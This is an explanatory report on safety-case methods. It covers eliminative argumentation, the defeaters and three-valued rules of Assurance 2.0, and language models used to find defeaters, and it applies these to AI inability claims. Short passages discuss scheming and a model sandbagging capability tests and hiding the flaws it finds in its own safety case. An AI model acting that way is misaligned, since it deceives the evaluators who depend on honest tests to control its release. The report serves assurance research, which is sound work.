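A safety case normally describes what its authors know when they submit it, but some of the most useful evidence, such as data from real operation, comes later. In the lamp argument, the doubt about a future power failure depends on such evidence. Diemert and colleagues, who include Goodenough and Weinstock, let an author put expected evidence into the diagram and mark it "UNA", for unavailable. The doubt stays at least partly open until the evidence arrives, so the diagram also serves as a plan for further work.

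In their version, each inference rule specifies how much confidence a particular combination of evidence would give that the doubt is resolved, on a scale of unknown, low, moderate and high. This scale replaces the Baconian count. In one example, the doubt is that a sorting routine contains a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that it doesn't, since neither can prove that there are no defects. A formal proof would raise this to high, but the proof isn't available yet, so confidence stays at moderate.

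A longer example comes from an air traffic control system that Raytheon Canada built. Controllers give each aircraft a code, and the software uses it to match radar data to the aircraft. If two aircraft have the same code, the software could display one aircraft's altitude as the other's. The claim is that codes are unique except for intervals short enough to tolerate. One doubt is that an aircraft may arrive from another airspace with a code already in use. The reply is that the system will detect the duplicate and that it can then be resolved in time. The evidence for detection is software tests, simulations and historical data.

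They then question whether the simulations cover enough operating conditions. The simulation scripts are based on real operations, but the analysis that would show whether they cover the known hazardous scenarios is unavailable. Under the paper's own rule, this leaves low confidence in the simulations' coverage. That rules out high confidence in the claims that depend on it, which are that the system detects duplicates in time and that it can deal with arriving aircraft. Someone who saw only the three kinds of evidence for detection might have been satisfied that it works.

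Like Cohen's grades, the new ones are ranks, which avoids the problem of adding up unequal doubts. The paper does not cite Graydon, so it is unclear whether his criticism prompted the change. Authors still have to choose the grades by engineering judgement, and a biased author can make a rule too generous as easily as a claim. Diemert and colleagues ask authors to give reasons for each grade, and say that how to combine different grades is still being researched. Diemert has since pursued the subject in a doctoral dissertation, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, which covers assurance during operation as well as before release.

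An open doubt is also easier to tolerate when the diagram shows that more evidence is planned. That evidence may be unfavorable, so Diemert and colleagues let counter-evidence, such as a report of a fault in a field trial, lower the confidence that a doubt is resolved. By then the system may already be in use. They reject requiring every doubt to be resolved, because real systems almost always have some that nobody can resolve, but they set no general limit on how much doubt is tolerable. Whoever approves the system has to decide whether moderate confidence is enough to start using it.

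## Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to argue directly that a system is safe and to attach doubts to that argument wherever they arise, whereas in eliminative argumentation the doubts make up the argument itself. Their framework, Assurance 2.0, sets a very demanding standard for the finished argument and has rules for working out how much of it a doubt calls into question.

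### Indefeasible confidence

The standard in Assurance 2.0 is indefeasible confidence. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines this as having answered every credible doubt so thoroughly that the team is confident none remains that could change the decision. Some doubts may remain if the team has identified them and is confident that they would not change the decision. Once the team meets this standard, it can stop working on the case. The standard is hard to meet because the world is uncertain and people understand it imperfectly, so Bloomfield and Rushby examine a case from four perspectives.

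Logical soundness matters most. An argument is valid if every claim rests on other claims, evidence or a stated assumption, and everything supports one top claim. Software can check validity because it doesn't depend on what the claims mean. A valid argument is sound if the reasons given for each step and each item of evidence are good, which people have to judge.

Probabilistic assessment is an optional step in which people put a number on their confidence in a case they have already judged sound. They may have less than full confidence even in an argument they judge indefeasible, because that judgement could be wrong. A team can use the numbers to compare arguments, for example to see how much confidence it would lose by using cheaper evidence for a less critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values. In August 2025 they stopped recommending the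 paper's two methods of calculation, and *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) presents a replacement.

Dialectical examination means arguing against the case, recording each doubt as a defeater and investigating it. The team treats some doubts as residual risk and justifies leaving them unresolved because the risk they pose is small enough.

### Exploratory and exact defeaters

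An exploratory defeater can point to any part of an argument, including a claim, an item of evidence, a reasoning step or another defeater. It only has to call its target into question, not contradict it, and people decide whether it does. It starts as a bare doubt, and whoever investigates it records the result as a subcase, a smaller argument underneath the defeater.

An exact defeater is the negation of a claim or of another defeater, so it is true if and only if its target is false. The exact defeater of "The model cannot do the task" is "The model can do the task", while "The testers were in a hurry" could only be an exploratory defeater.

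An author can use an exact defeater as a step in the main argument, and so put an eliminative argument inside a positive case. For example, the author attaches the defeater "The system is unsafe" to the claim "The system is safe" and then tries to refute the defeater. Refuting it shows that the system is not unsafe, which in classical logic means that it is safe. The original claim should have no other support. If it does, the software ignores that support while the exact defeater is in place.

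The software cannot detect whether one English sentence negates another, so the user has to mark a defeater as exact. Users can easily get this wrong. For example, "The model passes every test" is not the negation of "The model fails every test", because the model may pass some and fail others.

### The rules for true, false and unsupported

Bloomfield and colleagues assign every claim in the argument one of three values, working from the bottom of the diagram upwards. One value is "unsupported", which applies when a claim's support is incomplete or a challenge to it still stands.

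| Kind of claim | Value |
|---|---|
| An assumption | True |
| A claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
| A claim about what the evidence measured | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| A claim about what the measurement means | True if the evidence strongly favours it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it, unsupported if the evidence is weak |
| A claim that rests on other claims | True if the side claim and all the subclaims are true, otherwise unsupported |
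| A claim with an exploratory defeater | As before if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |
| A claim with an exact defeater | True if the defeater is false, false if the defeater is true, unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |

When an exploratory defeater points to a reasoning step or to evidence, it affects the claim directly above and overrides any support that claim has, even if nobody has investigated the defeater yet. Any claim that rests on an unsupported claim also becomes unsupported, so one unanswered defeater near the bottom is enough to make the top claim unsupported.

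Values move only up the argument, which Bloomfield and colleagues recognise is a simplification. If somebody objects that the developer has defined "the task" too narrowly, the tests further down may concern the wrong task, but the claims about them stay true. Bloomfield and colleagues think no calculation could settle which parts to change, so the team has to work that out for itself.

### An invented example

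The following AI example is invented. A developer claims that a model cannot break into a company network on its own, and builds this argument:

- **Top claim:** The model cannot do the task.
- **First subclaim:** The tests represent the task.
- **Second subclaim:** The model fails the tests at full elicitation, meaning that the testers did everything they could to bring out its ability.
- **Side claim:** A model that fails representative tests at full elicitation cannot do the task.

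Suppose the developer has good support for both subclaims and the side claim. All three are true, so the top claim is true.

A reviewer then adds an exploratory defeater, "The test runs lacked tools that users have", and points it at the second subclaim, because only that subclaim mentions full elicitation.

| State of the doubt | Defeater | Second subclaim | Top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
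| Refuted | False | True | True |
| Sustained | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |

While the doubt is open, the top claim is unsupported, although nobody has yet checked whether the reviewer is right.

The developer can refute the doubt by attaching the exact defeater "The test runs had every tool that users have" and supporting it with the test logs. The reviewer's defeater then becomes false, and the top claim is true again. A second exploratory defeater, such as "The reviewer may have read an old list of tools", would not be enough, because it would leave both the reviewer's doubt and the top claim unsupported. The rules don't give the top claim any credit for having survived the challenge. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, leave open whether answering a doubt should make people more confident than they were before anyone raised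 it.

Suppose the reviewer is right, because users can give the model a web browser and the testers did not. This sustains the doubt. The second subclaim is now unsupported, but not necessarily false, since the model might fail with a browser too. The top claim has the same value as when the doubt was open, so the developer has to check the defeater itself to know what to do. An open doubt needs investigation, while a sustained one requires a change to the argument and possibly the product. The developer could repeat the tests with a browser or stop offering the browser to users. If the model fails the new tests, the doubt no longer applies, and the developer can keep it in the case as a record.

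The developer could also accept the doubt as residual. The rules then count it as false, just as if someone had refuted it, and count the top claim as true.

### Why a false subclaim does not make the top claim false

Suppose the developer repeats the tests with a browser and the model passes most of them. The evidence now contradicts the second subclaim, so that subclaim becomes false, but the top claim only becomes unsupported. Marking the top claim as unsupported seems lenient when the model has just passed tests of a dangerous ability.

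The reason is that the argument runs in one direction. Write *W* for the side claim, *S*₁ and *S*₂ for the subclaims and *C* for the top claim:

$$(W \land S_1 \land S_2) \Rightarrow C$$

If everything on the left is true, *C* must be true, but if something on the left is false, *C* could be true or false. Concluding that *C* is false in that case is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. For example, rain makes a street wet, but a street can also be wet on a dry day because somebody has washed it. Likewise, if the tests don't represent the task, the first subclaim is false, but the model may still be unable to do the task.

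Passing representative tests is a good reason to think that the model can do the task, but this is a new inference that somebody has to add. The reviewer can attach the exact defeater "The model can do the task" to the top claim and support the defeater with the test results. If that support holds, the top claim becomes false.

Until somebody does this, the top claim has the same value whether the model has passed the tests or a reviewer has written down a vague worry. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that "unsupported" can work like "false", for instance when the top claim is that the *argument* establishes safety. Somebody deciding whether to release the model should probably refuse in both situations, but somebody deciding whether to withdraw a model already in use would want to know which had happened.

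*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that does pass "false" upwards. If the side claim is true, the main claim takes the combined value of the subclaims. If the side claim is false or uncertain, the main claim is uncertain. This would give the expected result for the model that passed its tests. But if the tests did not represent the task, the rule would also make the top claim false, meaning that the model can do the task. The rule is safe only when the side claim justifies the inference in both directions. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tried their method on real cases.

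### Joining subclaims with "and" or "or"

A positive argument depends on all its subclaims, so the author joins them with "and". Bloomfield and colleagues think this holds even when "or" looks natural. Suppose a system has two redundant parts and is safe as long as either one works. An author who used "or" could argue about only the first part, although nobody knows in advance which will be working. The two parts might also interfere with each other when both work. The author should therefore cover three situations and join them with "and": only the first part works, only the second works, and both work.

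In a negative argument, one good reason is usually enough. A reviewer who wants to show that the testers fell short of full elicitation might argue that they withheld tools, or allowed too few attempts, or missed signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. This follows from a standard rule of logic:

$$\neg(A \land B) \equiv \neg A \lor \neg B$$

An author still can't turn a positive argument into a negative one by negating every claim in it. For example, "The tests do not represent the task, so the model can do it" denies the antecedent again. The software has a separate "or" step so that authors have to choose it deliberately and assessors can see that they did.

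The published rule for "or" steps causes trouble for eliminative arguments. It makes the claim above the step true if the side claim and at least one subclaim are true, and otherwise leaves it unsupported. Suppose an author attaches the exact defeater "The model can do the task", lists three ways in which it might, and refutes all three. The rule makes the exact defeater unsupported rather than false, so the original claim stays unsupported too. This is reasonable if there may be a fourth way. But the original claim stays unsupported even if the author has a true side claim that there are no other ways, in which case the model cannot do the task. Bloomfield and colleagues' example of an eliminative argument, about an electric light, has the same structure. To get the right value, the author would have to turn the argument back into a positive one, by claiming that the model cannot do the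 task in any of the three ways and that there are no others.

Bloomfield and colleagues say they have always found "and" to be right in positive cases, except in reusable templates. AI inability arguments may be another exception. Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) argues that a model would need both stealth and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm this way, and that its model lacks one or the other. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which applies Assurance 2.0, lists this "or" among the case's departures from the notation. The "or" is logically sound, because if the harm requires both abilities, lacking either one prevents it. Showing that the model lacks both would still be safer, since the case would then hold even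 if it were wrong about one of them.

### What the software implements

The software for Assurance 2.0 is called Clarissa/ASCE. Clarissa is an addition to ASCE, Adelard's diagram editor. Honeywell, Adelard, the research institute SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas developed Clarissa with funding from the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA. Bloomfield works for Adelard, which supplies the software, and Rushby works for SRI.

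According to a note in the 2024 report that sets out the rules, the software did not yet support reasoning with false claims. Presumably it could show that an open doubt left the top claim unsupported, but not work out that a defeater was false. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, published that September and revised in August 2025, describes a plugin that applies the three-valued rules and shows which defeaters are still active and which the team has refuted. The developers therefore seem to have added the missing part, although neither document lists which rules the released version applies. Bloomfield and Rushby's web page for the software mentions tools for logical assessment and defeaters but does not list the rules either. Anyone who depends on the details, such as how the "or" step treats a set of refuted reasons, would do well to test them on a small example first.

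Another plugin translates an argument into a program for s(CASP), a logic engine that distinguishes claims proved false from claims that are unproved. Bloomfield and colleagues translate the main rules, including those for both kinds of defeater.

### Steps that count as sound until somebody objects

Clarissa/ASCE treats every reasoning step and every use of evidence as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater to it. In the invented example, the software therefore marks the top claim true before the reviewer arrives, no matter how long the developer spent examining the side claim. For claims about what the evidence measured, the software checks only that the evidence is present.

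Bloomfield and colleagues considered having people tick a box for each step they had judged sound. They chose defeaters instead because a defeater and its subcase, unlike a missing tick, record *why* somebody thinks a step is unsound. Defeaters also let the software handle doubts about soundness in the same calculation as everything else. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case sound only when human assessors agree with the justification for every step, so the default is not meant to be the final verdict.

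This is a good reason to record objections as defeaters, but it doesn't explain why a step that nobody has read should look the same as one that three experts have approved. The software could record both objections and approvals. People can approve a step without reading it, much as QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, but a named approval at least shows who was supposed to have checked the step.

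The default matters most when everyone examining the case wants the system approved. A single doubt can make the whole case unsupported, which gives critics a lot of power, but the team may have no critics. Assessors may also see little of the earlier criticism, because the software can hide defeaters from them. Bloomfield and colleagues offer this option partly for people who think assessors should judge a finished argument independently of its developers. They quote a colleague, Shankar, who calls an assurance argument "a brief, not a debate". But they also note that assessors who have doubts may want to see whether the developers considered the same ones and how they dealt with them.

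### Whether deductive arguments are possible for AI

In Assurance 2.0, every reasoning step should be deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim above them, either the step is a fallacy or some subclaims are missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. Their approach, which they call natural language deductivism, doesn't require mathematical certainty. Premises need only be "reasonable or plausible", though they add that belief in them must be indefeasible. In their 2020 paper, they also allow inductive steps "if absolutely necessary", and a team can record the gap in such a step as a residual doubt.

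An author can always make a step deductive, even in an argument about AI, by adding a side claim that fills the gap. In one of Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical examples, an AI company claims that it could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three subclaims cover the stages of the response, and the side claim is that the stages follow one another without delay. This makes the step deductive, but the company still has to show that all four claims are true. One subclaim is that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day. Barrett and colleagues think a doubt about this would quite likely be sustained, since attackers try to avoid detection and have sometimes exploited vulnerabilities for long periods before anyone noticed. There is also evidence that the company might not follow its own shutdown procedure under pressure.

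The invented example has the same problem. The side claim is that a model cannot do a task if it fails representative tests at full elicitation. If "full" means that no better method exists, the side claim is almost true by definition, but the second subclaim then requires the testers to know that no better method exists. If "full" means only that the testers tried every method they knew, the second subclaim is easier to support but the side claim becomes doubtful. Either way, a user might later find a new way of prompting the model that gets it to succeed, and an indefeasible argument is supposed to have ruled out credible new information of this kind.

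Bloomfield and Rushby say their 2024 paper mainly concerns traditional systems, such as aircraft flight controls, and that they consider AI elsewhere. They assume that developers design such systems on rational principles, and write that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works. Nobody understands a frontier model that well, so for these models indefeasible belief in the premises is harder to achieve than deductive reasoning.

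A developer can respond by weakening the claim. "The model cannot do the task" could become "The model cannot do the task with any method known in March". The developer could instead claim that the probability of anyone succeeding within six months is below some figure. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating a probability in the claim, and arguing for it like anything else, whenever it matters to the decision. Both weaker claims are easier to defend, but the first does not cover methods found after March, when the model will usually still be in use, and the developer may have little evidence for the figure in the second.

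## How reviewers and software search for defeaters

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend defeaters partly to record sceptical discussion for later developers and assessors. But the record contains only the doubts that somebody raised, so it misses any flaw that nobody noticed. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* points out that eliminative argumentation has the same limit. Researchers have tried to improve the search for defeaters by giving reviewers lists of doubts from earlier cases and by having language models suggest new ones.

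### A taxonomy of known defeaters

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, collected defeaters from published safety arguments and sorted them into categories that a reviewer can use as a checklist. They searched for papers published between 2004 and 2024. Many contained part of a safety case but no defeaters, and the search ended with six safety arguments from 10 papers, including the team's own work on small drones. Two of the researchers independently labelled each defeater, making up labels as they went, and then merged labels that overlapped. This produced seven categories, which they illustrate with drones:

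- **Logical fallacies:** The battery has never had a fault, so it is healthy.
- **Contextual:** The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery.
- **Evidence validity:** The tests that set the maximum wind speed did not include turbulent wind.
- **Requirements:** Nobody designed the diagnostics to check the communications system.
- **Structural:** A short circuit damages the transmitter, and there is no backup.
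- **Adversarial:** Somebody jams the radio link.
- **Uncertainty:** An unforeseen phenomenon makes the drone misidentify obstacles.

The 18 types in the first category come from a 2006 taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments. The battery example is an instance of arguing from ignorance, which is probably the most useful type for a reviewer of AI safety cases. A developer commits this fallacy by claiming that a model lacks a dangerous ability because no test revealed it, without showing that the tests would probably have done so. The evidence validity category is similarly useful because it directs the reviewer to conditions that the tests left out.

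Other entries are less helpful, such as "An unforeseen phenomenon", which gives a reviewer nothing specific to look for. The adversarial category covers people who attack the system, but not a system that deliberately does badly on its own tests, since drones don't do that. Gohar and colleagues warn that a list based on existing literature may reinforce familiar patterns and miss new risks. They tried the taxonomy on a case for a drone flight authorisation system that they were developing themselves, and left user studies for later, so it is still unknown whether the list helps reviewers find more defeaters.

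### Defeater Cards

The same group noticed that several published defeaters amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". In response, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for describing a defeater. The group reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for good documentation. Each card starts with an identifier, a tag, the type of defeater, the version, the date and the status, such as open or mitigated. The writer then answers six questions. The first case study is about a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and has to detect other aircraft.

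| Question | What the writer records | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The claim or evidence in doubt, the doubt itself and its source | The drone may miss an aircraft when its sensors disagree, as happened in simulations and test flights |
| Why? | The reasons, the assumptions and the severity | Several sensors are supposed to provide redundancy, but combining badly calibrated ones amplifies their errors |
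| Who? | The people and tools involved, and their expertise | Specialists in safety assurance, machine perception and drone regulation |
| When? | The trigger, the frequency and the stage of development | Glare or partial cloud, in 15% of 100 test missions |
| Where? | The component and the operating conditions | The software that combines sensor data, on daytime flights |
| How? | The response, its reliability, its limits and the remaining risk | Keep the camera from pointing near the sun, which is not possible on every aircraft |

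The card makes explicit an unstated assumption in the original argument, that more sensors make detection more reliable. It also lets reviewers notice two problems that they could not have noticed in a one-line defeater. The proposed response deals only with glare, though cloud, radar clutter and partly hidden objects are also possible causes. And the card reports delays of more than 1.5 seconds as a violation of a two-second limit, which needs an explanation.

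The second case study is about a molecular program, in which reactions between strands of DNA carry out logical operations. Such programs might one day control drug delivery inside the body. The claim is that the program reliably records the order in which its inputs arrive, but in laboratory experiments the timing drifted. The card shows that the stated timing tolerances came from idealised conditions, a fact left out of the original argument.

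In both studies, tests had revealed the problem before anyone filled in a card, so the results are evidence that the questions help people develop a doubt they already have, but not that they help people find new ones. The researchers wrote the cards themselves and have not yet run a user study. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out or misclassifies defeaters to make its case look robust. The "Why?" field is supposed to include the reasons for dismissing a doubt, but a doubt that the team left out has no card. Gohar and colleagues suggest formal criteria for completeness, automatic searches of failure records and third-party assessment.

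### Experiments with language models

A language model can suggest dozens of doubts in minutes. By 2025, proposals to use such models in certification were common enough that Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, checked whether any science supported them. The main experiments on finding defeaters used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are now old.

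In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) first asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about eliminative argumentation, such as what types of defeater exist. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average rating was 1.40. These ratings showed that the model could describe the notation accurately, but not that it could criticise a real argument.

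In a follow-up paper, *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues gave the model nine fragments of real safety cases with the defeaters removed. Eight came from the case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, from its own beam. One came from the Canadian air traffic control case. The prompt explained the three kinds of defeater and told the model to work step by step. The researchers varied whether it also included a worked example and background information about the system. They compared the model's suggestions with the 20 defeaters in the original fragments, using three measures of text similarity (higher is better). Two assessors also rated how reasonable the suggestions were, from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

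| Added to the prompt | Matching text | Overlap in wording (BLEU) | Similarity of meaning | Reasonableness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| An example | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| Background | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 3.89 |

The best rating, 2.94, means "moderately reasonable". The prompt with nothing added had the highest score for matching text, but assessors rated its suggestions close to unreasonable, so text similarity is a poor guide to quality. Unexpectedly, background information made the ratings worse when the prompt already had an example, but nine fragments are too few to draw a conclusion from this. The results may also overstate the model's ability, because both original cases appeared in 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo may have seen them in training. The researchers hoped that converting the fragments to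 a new text format would reduce this problem, but the content stayed the same.

Viger's 2025 talk, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, summarised a larger test of GPT-4 by a separate group. The model generated 171 defeaters for the CERN system and a car's adaptive cruise control. Reviewers judged that about 52% gave concrete information about what was wrong, where and why, and that about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In a user study, eight practitioners added about 32% of the model's suggestions to their safety cases.

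Gohar and colleagues built their own tool, CoDefeater, in 2024 and tried it on two systems. They later described such tools as promising but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses language models to review assurance cases, and claims to be the first work to do so. Newer models would probably suggest better defeaters than GPT-4 did, but *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, July 2026) still analyses the ones that GPT-4 generated for Viger's group.

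### Scoring against an incomplete list

Newer models don't solve the problem of how to score the results. Scoring a model's suggestions against the original list of defeaters assumes that the list is complete, which it almost never is. Suppose an argument has 30 real defeaters and the list contains 20 of them. A model suggests 20 defeaters, of which 10 are on the list and another 6 are real but new. Only half of the suggestions match the list, but 80% are real. The score counts the 6 new defeaters as errors, although they are the most useful part of the output. A model that reproduced the list exactly would get a perfect score but miss 10 real defeaters.

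Shahandashti and colleagues allowed for this by having the assessors judge whether a suggestion could reasonably have been on the list. But the list also determines what kind of doubt gets credit. All 20 of their reference defeaters describe something going wrong in the equipment or its operation, such as a damaged signal loop or a lost power supply. None is a doubt about a test result or a step of reasoning, so a model could match them all by suggesting hazards. Rohlinger and colleagues cite Graydon's similar observation that "defeater" has come to mean a hazard or failure condition instead of a flaw in logic. In an inability argument, the most useful doubts are often about the tests, so a high score on the CERN fragments would be weak evidence that a model can find those doubts.

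Expert ratings avoid the need for a complete list, but the experts disagree. Rohlinger and colleagues compared two experts' ratings of the defeaters from Viger's group. For the cruise control system, the experts gave the same rating to the "why" part of 42 out of 75 defeaters, which is 56%. Given how often each expert used each rating, chance alone would produce about 57%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, corrects for this:

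$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of zero means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Across both systems and all three parts of a defeater, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The values are low partly because the experts gave most defeaters one of the top two ratings, which makes chance agreement common. Still, a figure such as Viger's 52% could change a lot with different raters.

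Rohlinger and colleagues tried to replace the raters with a program. They trained it mostly on defeaters that the experts had rated alike, then tested it on those they had rated differently. They report an average accuracy score of 0.84 out of 1, but this seems to give credit for matching either expert, so if one expert gave a 1 and the other a 2, either answer would count as correct. For three of the four sets of "what" and "why" ratings, the program's agreement with each expert was close to chance.

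Comparing two separate searches gives a rough idea of how many defeaters both have missed. In the user study, according to Viger, only the humans identified about 23% of the defeaters and only the model identified about 30%. If these are shares of all the defeaters found, both identified the other 47%. For every 100 defeaters found, then, the humans found 70 and the model found 77, including 47 of the humans' 70, or 67%. If the model also found 67% of all the defeaters that exist, the total is

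$$\frac{77}{0.67} \approx 115$$

and about 15 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by checking how many of the animals they catch already carry a mark from an earlier catch. The estimate is probably too low here, because a defeater that is obvious to a human is likely to be obvious to a model as well. It also can't account for doubts that neither could have raised, such as those that depend on facts about the system that nobody wrote down.

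A team could also plant flaws in a copy of the case and measure what share of them a human or model reviewer finds. The team would have a complete list of the planted flaws, which it doesn't have for the flaws already in the case. A high share would give some support to a claim that the search was thorough. However, someone has to think of each flaw before planting it, so the test is least informative about unfamiliar flaws.

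### Whether a model can challenge a case it helped to write

Viger argues that language models are safer as critics than as authors. If a model invents a fact while writing a safety case, it creates false confidence, whereas a fact invented while criticising the case creates false doubt, which only wastes time. This is a good argument about individual suggestions, but it doesn't cover the search as a whole. A team that has answered 171 doubts may believe it has looked everywhere, even if the model missed the important one. A biased author can also discard the awkward suggestions. Viger's collaborators include staff of Critical Systems Labs, which has added the method to its safety case software.

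A model that helped to write the case is a less independent critic of it. If it wrote the case on the assumption that the test software worked, it may well rely on that assumption again when reviewing. Telling it to be adversarial gives it no new information. A different model would help, although models trained on similar text may miss similar problems. The GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo experiments provide no evidence about models reviewing their own arguments, because people wrote the arguments that the models criticised.

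The most capable critic of an AI developer's safety case may be the model that the case is about. A model that would sandbag a capability test might also choose not to report flaws it finds in the test. The developer can still use any valid doubts the model raises, but if it raises no others, that is not good evidence that none exist.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, distinguishes between people who produce good cases *because* they struggle with them and people who do so despite the struggle. If the struggle is what helps, a team that starts from a model's list of defeaters may also end up with a poorer understanding of its system, even if it finds more defeaters. The practitioners in Viger's study found the model especially useful as a check after a first pass, which lets engineers search for themselves before they see its suggestions. Someone other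 than the case's author could then decide which suggestions to reject and record the reasons.

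## Closing a doubt, and how weak rebuttals get through

A list of defeaters is useful only if someone deals with each one properly. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) explain what a team must do to refute a doubt, repair the argument or the system, or accept the doubt as residual.

### Refuting a doubt or repairing the case

A refutation needs its own argument and evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues call a refuted doubt "retired", and a team can keep it on record for later readers who have the same worry.

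They illustrate how to repair an argument with the example of a newly installed electric light. The electrician argues that the light is in order because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all are. A critic objects that any of them might work now and fail soon. The objection is fair, so the electrician must now claim that the light works and will keep working for a stated time under a stated pattern of use. The electrician adds a branch about the future to the argument, and can point out there that the bulb is a long-lasting LED.

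After a repair like this, the team can mark the doubt "addressed" and keep it as a comment. The comment may confuse readers because it criticises an argument that is no longer there, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend describing the problem and the fix alongside it. They also allow a team to mark a doubt "addressed" by hand if the team is satisfied the doubt is false but a full refutation would be tedious. The team can then leave the refutation unfinished and explain why in writing. Readers therefore have to check whether the team fixed a real fault or left a refutation unfinished.

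### When a team may accept a doubt

Nobody can settle every doubt. Engineers may design a system to survive two faults because experience suggests that this is enough, but a third fault is always possible. Bloomfield and Rushby let a team accept such a doubt if its risk is below a threshold of concern. To estimate the risk, the team combines the likelihood that it is wrong to dismiss the doubt with the worst harm that could follow. There are four levels:

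| Level | Meaning | Can the team accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt of this kind exceeds the threshold | No, the team must eliminate or reduce it |
| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if the team keeps the total under control |
| Manageable | The team has shown that a whole class of minor doubts stays below the threshold | Yes |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind stay below the threshold | Yes |

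Their example of a minor doubt comes from static analysis, in which a program checks software without running it. The program can't settle every question, so people check the rest by hand and sometimes make mistakes. Ten such checks "might be OK, but not 100". Any number of warnings about programming style might be negligible.

Bloomfield and Rushby don't allow a suspected error in a reasoning step to remain as a residual doubt. If somebody suspects that the subclaims don't establish the claim above them, the team must investigate and eliminate the doubt. If the written justification for the step is merely unconvincing, the team may sometimes accept that. The two problems are hard to tell apart, because an unconvincing justification is often why people suspect that a step is wrong, so an author who wants to finish can describe a suspected error as a weak justification.

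Estimating the risks and the threshold is harder. For now, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that experts do this by "best-efforts" review, though they concede that it is difficult even for the hand checks in static analysis. A team can collect figures on how often people make mistakes, but it can hardly know what harm an unknown bug would cause. The estimates matter because the rules for calculating the top claim treat an accepted doubt as false. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is odd to become confident that a system has no faults by ignoring doubts that might expose some.

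### Five ways to close a doubt badly

In the following invented examples, a developer claims that a model cannot break into a company network on its own, because it failed a set of tests.

The weakest reply to a doubt just restates the original claim. For example, a reviewer writes that the testers may not have brought out the model's full ability, and the developer replies that they did. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against answering "not A" with "not not A", because then "we have achieved nothing". Their software should leave the doubt open, because the reply has no support. But the developer can get around this by entering the reply as an assumption, which the rules count as true, or by marking the doubt "addressed" by hand.

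A developer can also answer a doubt with evidence that has the suspected flaw. Suppose a reviewer suspects that the grading software records successful break-ins as failures. The developer repeats all the tests with the same software, gets the same results and closes the doubt. More results from that software would not help. Someone needs to read the test logs or grade the tests in another way.

Sometimes the reply is true and well supported but answers a weaker doubt than the one raised. The reviewer asks whether an attacker with six months could succeed where the testers failed in two weeks. The developer replies that the testers tried every published prompting method. That answers a doubt about the choice of methods, but not the doubt about time. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar mismatch from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour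 to its planes. The data came only from planes that had returned, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These figures seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But they suggested that planes could survive hits to the fuselage, while planes with badly damaged engines had not returned. Abraham Wald therefore advised armouring the engines.

A developer can also close a doubt too soon by promising future work. Suppose a reviewer points out that users can give the model a web browser, but the testers did not. The developer schedules new tests for next quarter and marks the doubt closed. The plan is sensible, but it isn't evidence about what the model can do today. In Diemert and colleagues' notation, the doubt would stay at least partly open until the results arrive.

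The developer could instead limit the claim to what the present evidence covers. Bloomfield and Rushby explain aircraft approval this way. Flight tests before approval are far too few to justify confidence in a new aircraft type's whole service life, but they may justify confidence in the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a serious failure, that record helps justify confidence in a longer period and a larger fleet. The approach depends on prompt reporting and investigation of incidents, and on an authority that can ground the fleet. An AI developer who relies on later evidence needs some equivalent, such as the ability to withdraw the model.

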